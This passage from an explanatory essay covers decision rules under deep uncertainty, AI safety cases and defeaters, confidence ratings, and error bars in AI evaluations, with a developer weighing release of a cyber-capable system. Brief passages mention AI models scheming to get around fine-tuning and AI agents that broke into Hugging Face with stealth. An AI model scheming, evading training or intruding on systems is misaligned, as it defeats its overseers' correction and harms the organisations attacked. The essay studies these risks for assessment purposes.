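| Laplace | unchanged | all | mean | **30** | 26.7 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | unchanged | best and worst | weighted mean | −6 | **7** | 0 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | regret | worst | – | 60 | **50** | 120 |
| Satisficing, t = 20 | acceptable or not | all | mean | **2/3** | **2/3** | 0 |

The same payoffs can therefore justify any of the three options. Hurwicz's rule alone can select each of them, depending on α. It selects holding if α is below 0.22, staged release between 0.22 and 0.44, and release above that. The satisficing score also depends heavily on t. At t = −25, staged release and holding pass in every scenario, while at t = 100 only release ever passes.

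Minimax regret also gives an answer for the interval from 0.02 to 0.20, which did not help someone calculating expected loss. A developer who withholds misses a gain of 8 at 0.02, while one who releases loses 10 at 0.20. Withholding has the smaller maximum regret, so minimax regret favours it. The Bayesian average of 0.08 favoured release, so choosing robustness over a forecast can change the developer's decision.

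McPhail and colleagues think the right metric depends on the decision. They suggest satisficing for a city's water supply, because meeting demand is a hard constraint. Regret is more suitable if planners worry about paying for desalination plants that turn out to be unnecessary. Where failure would be severe, they expect planners to give more weight to the bad scenarios. The developer's $25 million threshold resembles the water constraint, but satisficing has a serious drawback for AI risk because it treats a loss of $26 million the same as a loss of $26 billion.

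### When the metrics agree

McPhail and colleagues expected two metrics to rank options alike when they use similar transformations and when the same option tends to come out ahead in most scenarios. They tested this on three water-planning problems:

- Southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes. They scored each plan by the share of years in which supply meets demand, in 125 scenarios.
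- Lake Como in Italy, with 19 policies for releasing water from the lake and 28 climate scenarios. They scored flood prevention and irrigation separately.
- The Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 flood-protection plans and 3,000 scenarios. They scored damage and casualties.

For each pair of metrics, they counted how often both ranked the same one of two options higher. These are some of the results.

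| Pair of metrics | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Laplace and Hurwicz | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Laplace and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
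| Laplace and percentile-based peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

(Maximax scores an option by its best payoff. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option's worse results fall below its own median, and "peakedness" describes the shape of the distribution of results.)

How a metric combines its values mattered most. Metrics that end in a sum, a mean or a single value mostly agreed with one another and mostly disagreed with peakedness. Among the exceptions, maximin did badly in Adelaide because many plans had a reliability of zero in the worst scenario, so it ranked them as equal. The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como, another exception, comes from changes in snowfall and snowmelt that make the results lopsided. The metric for undesirable deviations reflects this lopsidedness, unlike minimax regret.

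Metrics can rank most pairs of options the same way and still differ on which option is best. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves about 128 pairs in dispute, and those may include the pair formed by the two best plans. In the developer's table, Laplace and minimax regret both rank the two kinds of release above holding and differ only on which kind ranks first. The comparison also left out satisficing, so it doesn't show how much the choice of metric matters for a developer with a fixed threshold.

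According to McPhail and colleagues, if one option beats another in every scenario, every metric will rank them the same way. That is true of the five metrics in the developer's example, apart from possible ties, but not of metrics that reward evenness. An option that yields 100, 50 and 1 beats one that always yields 0, yet it ranks worse on undesirable deviation, with 49 against 0. An analyst should use that metric only alongside one that measures how good the results are.

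### An option nobody picks can change the choice

Suppose a contract now obliges the developer to release the system in some form, and so rules out holding it. If attackers gain most, the best available payoff is now −20 instead of 0, so the regret from full release falls from 60 to 40. The regret changes even though losing the option to hold shouldn't matter, since minimax regret had favoured staged release.

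| Option | Defenders gain most | Roughly even | Attackers gain most | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 0 | 40 | **40** |
| Staged release | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Full release now has the smaller maximum regret, even though the payoffs of the two remaining options have not changed and the developer has learned nothing new about criminals. The rule therefore violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding or removing an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the others.

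Anderson and Zachary explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) that this lets people manipulate the decision. They prove that any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds a suitable decoy. In the developer's original table, holding is strictly best when attackers gain most. An opponent of release could therefore propose an emergency defence service that loses 60 in the first two scenarios and earns 110 in the third. The maximum regrets become 170 for release, 130 for staged release, 120 for holding and 180 for the service itself. Proposing the service makes holding the minimax regret choice, even though nobody wants the service. Anderson and Zachary particularly worry about cases where competing firms propose the projects, and they report that Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax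 regret to choose which network projects to start.

They also prove that the problem goes well beyond this rule. When there are at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants both regret and independence therefore ends up with probabilities anyway, which is a strong result for the Bayesian side.

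Defenders can reply that the option to hold was relevant all along. Regret measures avoidable loss, and without that option the developer can't avoid losing at least 20 if attackers gain most, so it makes sense to blame full release only for the other 40. Anderson and Zachary cite work by Stoye, who derived minimax regret from eight axioms, including a weaker form of independence. Under this axiom, a new option can't change the choice (except by being chosen itself) if, in each scenario, some existing option does at least as well. The emergency service doesn't meet this condition because it sets a new best payoff when attackers gain most. This seems a reasonable defence of the rule for a single honest decision-maker, but a weak one when the people proposing options have an interest in the result.

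Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best, since one extreme proposal has less effect on a median. In the developer's table, staged release then stays ahead even with the decoy, the emergency service, on the list. But deleting "hold" leaves only two options, with the median halfway between them, and still changes the choice to full release.

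Maximin avoids the problem because it never compares an option's payoff with the best available. However, its choice can depend entirely on a scenario where every option goes badly. Suppose a rival's system sets off a wave of attacks whatever our developer does, and the payoffs are −200 for release, −201 for staged release and −202 for holding. Maximin now favours release because it is better by 1 in this scenario, despite the possible loss of 60 in another. Minimax regret still favours staged release. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with minimax cost, the equivalent of maximin for payoffs, and 0.329 with minimax regret.

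### Choosing scenarios instead of probabilities

Critics also object that an analyst who refuses to assign probabilities still assigns them implicitly by choosing the scenarios. This is easiest to see with Laplace's rule. Suppose an analyst splits "attackers gain most" into two scenarios, one where they gain through phishing and one where they gain through software flaws, with the same payoffs in both. The bad result now counts twice, so the average for release drops from 30 to 7.5 and the average for staged release drops from 26.7 to 15, which puts staged release ahead.

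Splitting a scenario does not affect maximin or minimax regret, but those rules depend on the extremes. If the loss from release when attackers gain most were 45 instead of 60, full release would have the smallest maximum regret in the original table. The middle scenario could change a lot without affecting the result.

Something similar happened in British electricity planning. National Grid, which then ran the system, had to recommend in 2015 how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. Too little would risk blackouts and too much would waste money. In each scenario, the cost of securing x megawatts was

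cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

National Grid applied minimax regret to five main scenarios and 14 variations, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme variations alone determined this figure. The other 17 scenarios would have made a difference only if they had become more extreme than those two. This follows from a general result that if a planner chooses n quantities on continuous scales, and the costs or regrets have a suitable convex shape, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. More scenarios can matter when the planner is choosing yes-or-no projects. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three such projects where removing any one of five scenarios changes the choice. National Grid examined the issue in detail in 2017 and found that year's recommendation robust, but a government-appointed panel was still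 concerned about the two extreme scenarios in 2021.

A defender of robustness can reply that it's easier to agree that something could happen than to agree on how likely it is. That's true, but minimax regret can then let a barely plausible scenario decide everything. Anderson and Zachary offer a compromise, in which planners state only the comparisons of likelihood that they can defend, such as that an extreme scenario is no more likely than the core scenario it varies. They then look for the option with the smallest expected regret under the worst probabilities that those comparisons allow:

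choose x to minimise: max over allowed p of Σ p(s) × r(x, s)

Suppose the developer accepts only that each extreme scenario is no more likely than "roughly even". For release, the worst allowed case puts half the probability on "roughly even" and half on "attackers gain most", which gives an expected regret of 30. The worst-case expected regret is 25 for staged release and 75 for holding. Staged release is again the best option, but the middle scenario now affects the result, and anyone who disputes the result can challenge a specific claim about likelihood.

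Planners can also use probabilities for some uncertainties and robustness for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, using 100 versions of the models that combine economics with climate science, built from published components. The researchers didn't assign probabilities to the 100 structures because there is no consensus on how likely each component is to be right. For each structure, they averaged over uncertain parameters to find the best policy, then ranked the 100 resulting policies by maximum regret. According to the paper's title, robustness led to faster emissions cuts. One reason to take structure seriously is that the 2023 version of DICE, the most popular of these models, has a different climate component from the 2016 version (Cai 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*).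 The ransomware analysts who disagree about new gangs have a similar problem.

### From climate to AI policy

Robert Lempert, one of the originators of robust decision making at RAND, restates the case for these methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). He argues that some transformation of society is inevitable after 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity, and that it is sure to surprise experts and decision-makers. Under those conditions, he thinks, predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He wants analysts to use several models, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. In his chapter on climate, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he questions the common assumption that science should aim mainly to reduce uncertainty. A Bayesian would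 share some of that doubt, since information that can't change a decision has no value on either view.

It is harder to show that people with different outlooks will converge on the same option. *Engaging multiple worldviews with quantitative decision support* (2020) tried the method on a simple model of a lake and its users. It found solutions separately for three worldviews, judged each set from the standpoint of the other two, and used the results to reframe the problem and look for strategies that didn't depend on a single worldview. Because the exercise was stylised, it demonstrates a procedure but does not show whether real opponents would accept the result.

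Work on AI so far consists mostly of proposals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments preparing for AI emergencies. Because a wide set of scenarios would produce a longer list of useful capabilities than any government could afford, the paper would prioritize capabilities that are valuable in many futures and inexpensive protection against the most severe ones. Governments would revisit the list when conditions cross agreed signposts. Otherwise, it warns, they may just react to whichever risk is getting attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also wants agencies to prepare for a range of futures, and suggests concrete triggers for revising their plans. For example, planners would have to revise assumptions that depend on slower progress if AI systems could complete software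 projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research.

*Rebooting AI governance* proposes using methods for deep uncertainty in AI governance, partly because the field deals with a system made up of both people and technology. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* gives more practical detail, proposing open-source software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios and that think tanks could adapt to test their own policies. One example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the right response would depend on whether chip factories survive, what the US government has stockpiled and how other governments react. The paper also notes that think tanks adapting the same model may all make the same mistakes, and that signposts may come too late because companies and governments have reasons to keep important developments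 secret.

The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. There is still no known example of a completed robust decision analysis of an AI policy, though one may exist. Water and climate planners have shown that the calculations are feasible, but they had models that connect a policy to its results, such as how much water a new desalination plant adds in a dry year. The cybercrime model by Murray and colleagues might be a starting point. An analyst could replace its probability distributions with ranges and search for the conditions in which each release policy fails. However, the model doesn't include defenders' responses or safeguards, so it can't yet distinguish a staged release from a full one.

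## The view that confidence should be argued and margins added

Forecasting requires probabilities, and searching for robust options requires a model that links each option to its results. Someone assessing a new AI system may have neither. In that case, many safety engineers would write out the reasoning in full, rate the evidence for each step, and act cautiously where doubt remains.

The first argument for this view is that people often read a probability without considering the evidence behind it. If a developer tells its board that the chance of a dangerous system is 0.08, the board will probably compare that with a threshold of 0.10 and move on, whether the figure came from 200 incident reports or an afternoon of guesswork. A sentence like "criminals could not cheaply retrain this system, because our two attempts failed" is harder to misread. A critic can ask who made the attempts and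 on what budget, without needing a rival probability, and the board can see that two attempts isn't many.

Some doubts also lose their meaning when expressed as percentages. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI systems that advise professionals. A doctor can put a 70% probability on a bacterial infection, but deciding whether to record possible domestic abuse requires interpreting what a patient has said, and more data may still leave several legitimate interpretations. A risk assessor has a similar problem when deciding whether an AI system "helped" a criminal by giving advice the criminal could have found in a textbook.

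### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain the document from the start of development until they decommission the system.

A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings. *Evidence* is data that bears on a claim, such as a test result. An *argument* connects evidence to a claim, or several small claims to a larger one, and each connection needs a justification, called a *warrant*. For example, our developer might claim that its system gives moderately skilled criminals no substantial help, and cite the 40 solved tasks out of 100 as evidence. The warrant would be that the tasks resemble real break-ins and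 that 40 is too few to matter. People would probably disagree mostly about that warrant, which is missing when only the score is reported.

A developer can argue that a system is unable to do the harm (an *inability* argument), that it could do the harm but safeguards will stop it (a *control* argument), or that it could do the harm but can be trusted not to.

### Recording doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe a method that records doubts, which they call *defeaters*, as part of the safety case. They want confidence to depend on how many defeaters the team has dealt with and how severe those were. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried the method on an inability argument about cyber misuse. They added hypothetical details to a template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues.

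The top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This depends partly on the claim that the system poses no risk of *novel* attacks. Nobody can test a system for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the argument relies on a quick response: the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the system offline within 7 days. A further claim is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the 7 days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. The 7 days are the sum of three claims:

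- Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day.
- Staff update the safety case within 5 days.
- The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false.

These add up to 7 days only if each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. The argument includes this assumption as an explicit warrant, so a reviewer is likely to ask about delays.

A defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, to doubt its evidence, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. The team recorded as a defeater for the monitoring claim that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The shutdown claim is based on a successful drill, and its defeater is that executives under pressure to keep a product running may ignore the protocol. While a defeater remains open, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The team can close a defeater by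 refuting it or by changing the system or the argument. The team can also accept a minor doubt as a residual risk, but must then assess that risk.

This last option turned out to be awkward. If doubt remains about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack, someone has to estimate the harm from an unknown kind of attack, which is the problem monitoring was supposed to solve.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a tally of defeaters, or doubts about the argument, called a Baconian probability. A team that has resolved six of eight defeaters writes 6|8. The tally doesn't show how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and one of the two that remain could invalidate the whole argument.

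Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to check how much the evidence changed their confidence in a claim. One measure of this weight, for a claim C and evidence E, is P(C|E) − P(C). A drill that raises the team's confidence from 0.90 to 0.92 has a weight of 0.02, while one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.80 has a weight of 0.50. This prevents a team from crediting a test with confidence the team already had. However, the method doesn't specify how much weight is enough.

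### Asking fifty copies of a language model

Barrett and colleagues also wanted probabilities for the individual claims and defeaters. To get them, they ran a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and estimate again. They had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. They gave the most weight to the simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

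The team tested the process on 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and reports that it was better calibrated on them than the site's own forecasts. The team then used it to estimate how likely eight defeaters from the template were to hold. Seven received estimates of 62% to 73%. The eighth, that models scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) and so get around fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 percentage points.

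The consistency across fifty copies of one model helps an outsider reproduce a figure, but it is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the copies share the same blind spots. It also seems suspicious that the figures for seven quite different doubts, from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators, all fell within 11 points of one another.

### How confidence shrinks

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An assessor who doesn't know how the claims are related can instead add up the doubts:

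P(all true) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

When a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, being 95% sure of each claim is compatible with anywhere from 50% to 95% confidence in the conclusion. The figure is 50% if no two claims can be false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up to 50%. It is 95% if the claims are either all true or all false.

Barrett and colleagues treat independence as an assumption of both methods, but the minimum confidence found by adding doubts holds however the claims are related. This matters because claims about AI safety often share causes of failure. For example, monitoring and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget.

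For the 7-day argument, they assigned illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three claims given their evidence, and 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 to the four warrants. Multiplying all seven gives an overall confidence of about 0.17. The doubts (one minus each probability) sum to 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each of the seven probabilities would need to be about 99.3%, and the argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

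The arithmetic also penalises thoroughness, because each extra claim that isn't certain lowers the total. An analyst may correct for this by hand, but that brings back much of the subjectivity the calculation was supposed to control. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals only for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In their example, refuting the monitoring defeater raises the total from 0.17 to 0.25 and refuting the shutdown defeater raises it to 0.20, so the monitoring defeater is more valuable to refute. In a later paper, cited in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. The 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed were generally more sceptical still, with 13 having negative opinions of quantitative methods and one having a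 positive opinion.

A developer can raise confidence by building an argument that doesn't need every claim to hold. If either of two independent lines of support would be enough, and each has a 0.80 probability of holding, the probability that at least one holds is 0.96. The developer can also make a weaker claim. "The probability of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%" is easier to support than "there is no unacceptable risk". But the assessor then has to estimate a probability, so arguing for confidence often supplements forecasting instead of replacing it.

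### Rating the evidence

A single probability can't show how much evidence supports it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, deal with this by using subjective logic, which divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, and the usual settings for a true-or-false claim,

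belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

A claim with one piece of evidence for it and none against has belief of 0.33, disbelief of 0 and uncertainty of 0.67. A claim with 19 for and 9 against has 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07. The expected probability is two-thirds for both claims, but an assessor would be wise to investigate the first one further. Each set of three numbers corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution, wide for the first claim and narrow for the second, so the numbers offer a Bayesian nothing new. They are still useful because many reports include only the average.

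Other assessors rate the evidence in words. The strong, moderate and weak grades that Wilson and colleagues recommend come from the risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven, who use them to rate *strength of knowledge*. Their criteria are whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether plenty of reliable data exist, whether experts agree, and whether anyone understands the process well enough to predict it. Knowledge is strong if it meets every relevant criterion and weak if it clearly fails any of them. The forecast that release will attract new ransomware gangs would be weak on all four. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that a probability with such a grade is more informative and trustworthy than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement.

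The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates evidence and agreement separately. Its authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. In the ransomware case, the ratings might look like this:

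| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system solves about 40 of these 100 tasks | Robust | High | Very high |
| Criminals can't cheaply retrain the system | Limited | High | Medium |
| Release will attract new gangs | Limited | Low | Very low |

The second row shows why the panel keeps the two ratings separate. Experts may agree because they have all read the same two failed attempts, and a single rating would hide this. When IPCC authors can quantify a finding, they also use a likelihood scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence describes the support for a finding and is not a probability.

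Fixed ranges partly answer the complaint that words are vague, but "limited" and "moderate" have no such ranges. A developer that wants to release a system can choose the word that makes the risk sound smaller. Safety cases have the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues sometimes struggled to work out what the template's wording meant, and they warn that "uplift" can mean one thing at the top of an argument and something weaker further down. They suggest defining an unacceptable risk as, for example, more than a given probability of losing more than a given sum.

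Confidence ratings also have no stated error rate. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a probability of 0.08 each, about eight should happen, but nobody knows how often a "medium confidence" finding should turn out wrong. Defenders of ratings can reply that forecasts of rare catastrophes are almost as hard to score. Organisations could also estimate an error rate for each confidence level by recording how often they later overturned findings at that level. Numerical forecasts are still easier to check when the outcome is soon known.

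### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case doesn't help much if the person who signs it can't follow it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this will become more common, because developers are in a hurry and AI systems can now write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They consider a good safety case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding.

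They propose adding an *Understanding Basis* and a *Personal Understanding Statement*. The Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are "true enough", and whether it fits with what is known elsewhere. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker then has to show that they can reason about the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker may defer to an expert on some points but must say why, and must also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

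A team of four tried this over 12 weeks for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The team began with a published safety case for the underlying model, but found that it relied on oversight inside the developer's company, which a customer doesn't get. They added controls and changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence. However, this was a role-play by people who were developing the method, and they did not run the tests they had designed of a decision-maker's understanding. RobotCorp's own safety case also included a target of 1 in 10,000 that nobody had derived, which the team recorded as an open defeater.

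Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also expect inability arguments like the one in the 2025 study will probably stop working for the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. If they're right, safety cases will have to rely more on control arguments, which depend on how well people and safeguards perform.

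### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

Even a good argument leaves some doubt, and the developer still has to decide. One option is a precautionary rule, which treats the system as above the danger threshold unless the developer can rule that out. Let p be the probability that the system is above the threshold, and let ε be the largest probability that still counts as "ruled out". The developer restricts the system whenever p > ε. With the opposite burden of proof, the developer restricts it only when there is convincing evidence of danger, say p > 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, the two rules disagree for every p between 0.05 and 0.95.

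Some developers now use the words "cannot rule out" themselves, while others are closer to the opposite rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that assigns a system to the critical level "if we assess that it would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A developer that has tested very little could hardly reach that conclusion, so under this wording ignorance may keep a system below the critical level indefinitely.

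The precautionary rule can also fail in the opposite way, by always triggering. This happens if "ruled out" means a probability of zero, because no test can deliver zero. The developer has to set ε in advance and have tests that can bring p below it. The earlier test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If p starts at 0.08 and this test raises no flag, p falls to 0.019, which rules out danger at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. A second clean test of the same quality, with independent errors, would lower p to about 0.004. The poor test, which flags 12% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, would only lower p from 0.08 to 0.078. An evaluator who works under this rule therefore needs to report how often a test misses a dangerous system, which a capability score does not show.

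A Bayesian will notice that choosing ε amounts to assigning a value to the harm. With a gain of 10 from a safe release, restricting the system at p > 0.01 maximises expected value only if the loss from a dangerous one is 990. A defender of the rule can accept this and still prefer the rule, because the developer commits to ε before seeing the results and then only has to show whether p is above or below it.

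The objection that caution can point in both directions is harder to answer. Our developer can't rule out that withholding the system will leave hospitals with flaws it would have found. If the rule applies to withholding the system as well as releasing it, it forbids both. Its defenders have to limit it to particular harms, usually irreversible ones, and explain why those deserve priority, which is a judgement about values.

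A safety margin is a less drastic form of caution. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. The example doesn't mention a margin. Suppose the estimate has normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.05. To have only a 5% chance of accepting a system whose true score is 0.25, the organisation needs a margin of 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.08. The highest acceptable estimate is then about 0.17, so the system fails. With a standard error of 0.03, the limit would be 0.20 and the system would pass.

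A margin of this kind has a stated error rate, but it covers only random error. If the testers overlooked a better set of tools, every estimate will be too low, and the organisation needs an additional margin that no formula can supply. If the total margin were as large as the threshold, every system would fail. More runs of the same test justify a smaller allowance for random error, but only a test with better tools could justify reducing the additional margin.

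## What a test score can and cannot show

A developer that leaves a margin for random error needs to know how large that error is. Statisticians have good methods for estimating it, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that AI evaluators have adopted them unevenly and often treat a language model as if it always gave the same answer. People disagree more about how well error bars can capture epistemic uncertainty about a system. An interval calculated from the developer's score of 40 can cover the score from a rerun, or from other tasks if they resemble the ones in the test, but not the score the system would get with tools that nobody tried.

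### Two intervals for one score

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and a single score has a different interval for each. Suppose the developer's system always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 40. As a measure of benchmark accuracy, the score is subject only to error from chance on those 20 tasks. Generalized accuracy adds a second source of error, because the 100 tasks may be easier or harder than the larger population they were drawn from.

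For n tasks with K runs of each, the variances of the two estimates are

benchmark accuracy: W / (n × K)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × K)

W is the within-task variance, which is the average of p × (1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the system's chance of solving a task. B is the between-task variance, or how much p differs from one task to another. Here W is 0.05 and B is 0.19, which gives these 95% margins:

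| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 points | ±9.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.4 points | ±8.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±8.5 points |

Running each task ten times removes two-thirds of the error in estimating the model's score on this benchmark, but hardly any of the error in estimating its score on similar tasks. The developer would need four times as many tasks to halve the ±8.5 margin of error.

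Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the results by √n, which gives ±9.6 here. According to *New Report*, a summary of the work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this method is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. The summary also reports that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then claim that one model is better at these questions, but not that it is better at questions of this kind in general.

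Keller and colleagues recommend estimating the variances with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI system − difficulty of the question

where the difficulties come from a normal distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates from the data. That spread gives the between-question variance, and what remains is inconsistency on the same question. They tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). It gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check. The invented system above would fit badly, for example, because 80 of its 100 tasks are at the extremes.

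Splitting the variance can also show differences that an average hides. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with questions about whether an argument is valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent on each individual table question than on each argument question, but that the table questions differed more from one another than the argument questions did.

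This matters for misuse because a criminal can usually try again. With ten attempts at each task, the developer's system would solve about 50 of the 100. Another system with a 40% chance of solving each task would also score 40 on a single attempt, but with ten attempts it would solve about 99. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in k attempts *pass@k*. Measuring it directly takes many runs, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates it by fitting a mixture of beta distributions to results from repeated runs of one system. Its estimates from five runs per task closely track a reference based on 80 runs.

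### Whether the average is the right target

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and asked for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

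In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University welcomed the draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", but thought that the draft relied too heavily on accuracy. An agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools) might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, or on a different 30% in each run. Its accuracy is 70% either way, but an operator can plan around the failures only if the same tasks fail each time. The researchers therefore asked NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective in its own right. Their evidence came from over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, scored on twelve reliability metrics.

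Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the study in full, by then with 15 models. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, changed data formats, and asked agents how confident they were. The twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over tasks of

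(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 1, one that it solves half the time scores 0, and one that it solves 70% of the time scores only 0.16. Five runs is few for this purpose. A task that is really a coin flip would score 0.2 on average, because five flips never split evenly.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models stated confidence levels that better matched their success rates, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

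Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. They keep safety out of the overall score so that good averages elsewhere can't hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with serious violations in 1%. Severity is also capped at 1, however bad the result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an evaluator should report how often each level of severity occurs as well as the average.

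### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the developer also worries that its system will delete a customer's data while fixing code. It runs the system 300 times, independently, and nothing gets deleted. If the probability of a deletion is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 1%. In general, for n clean runs,

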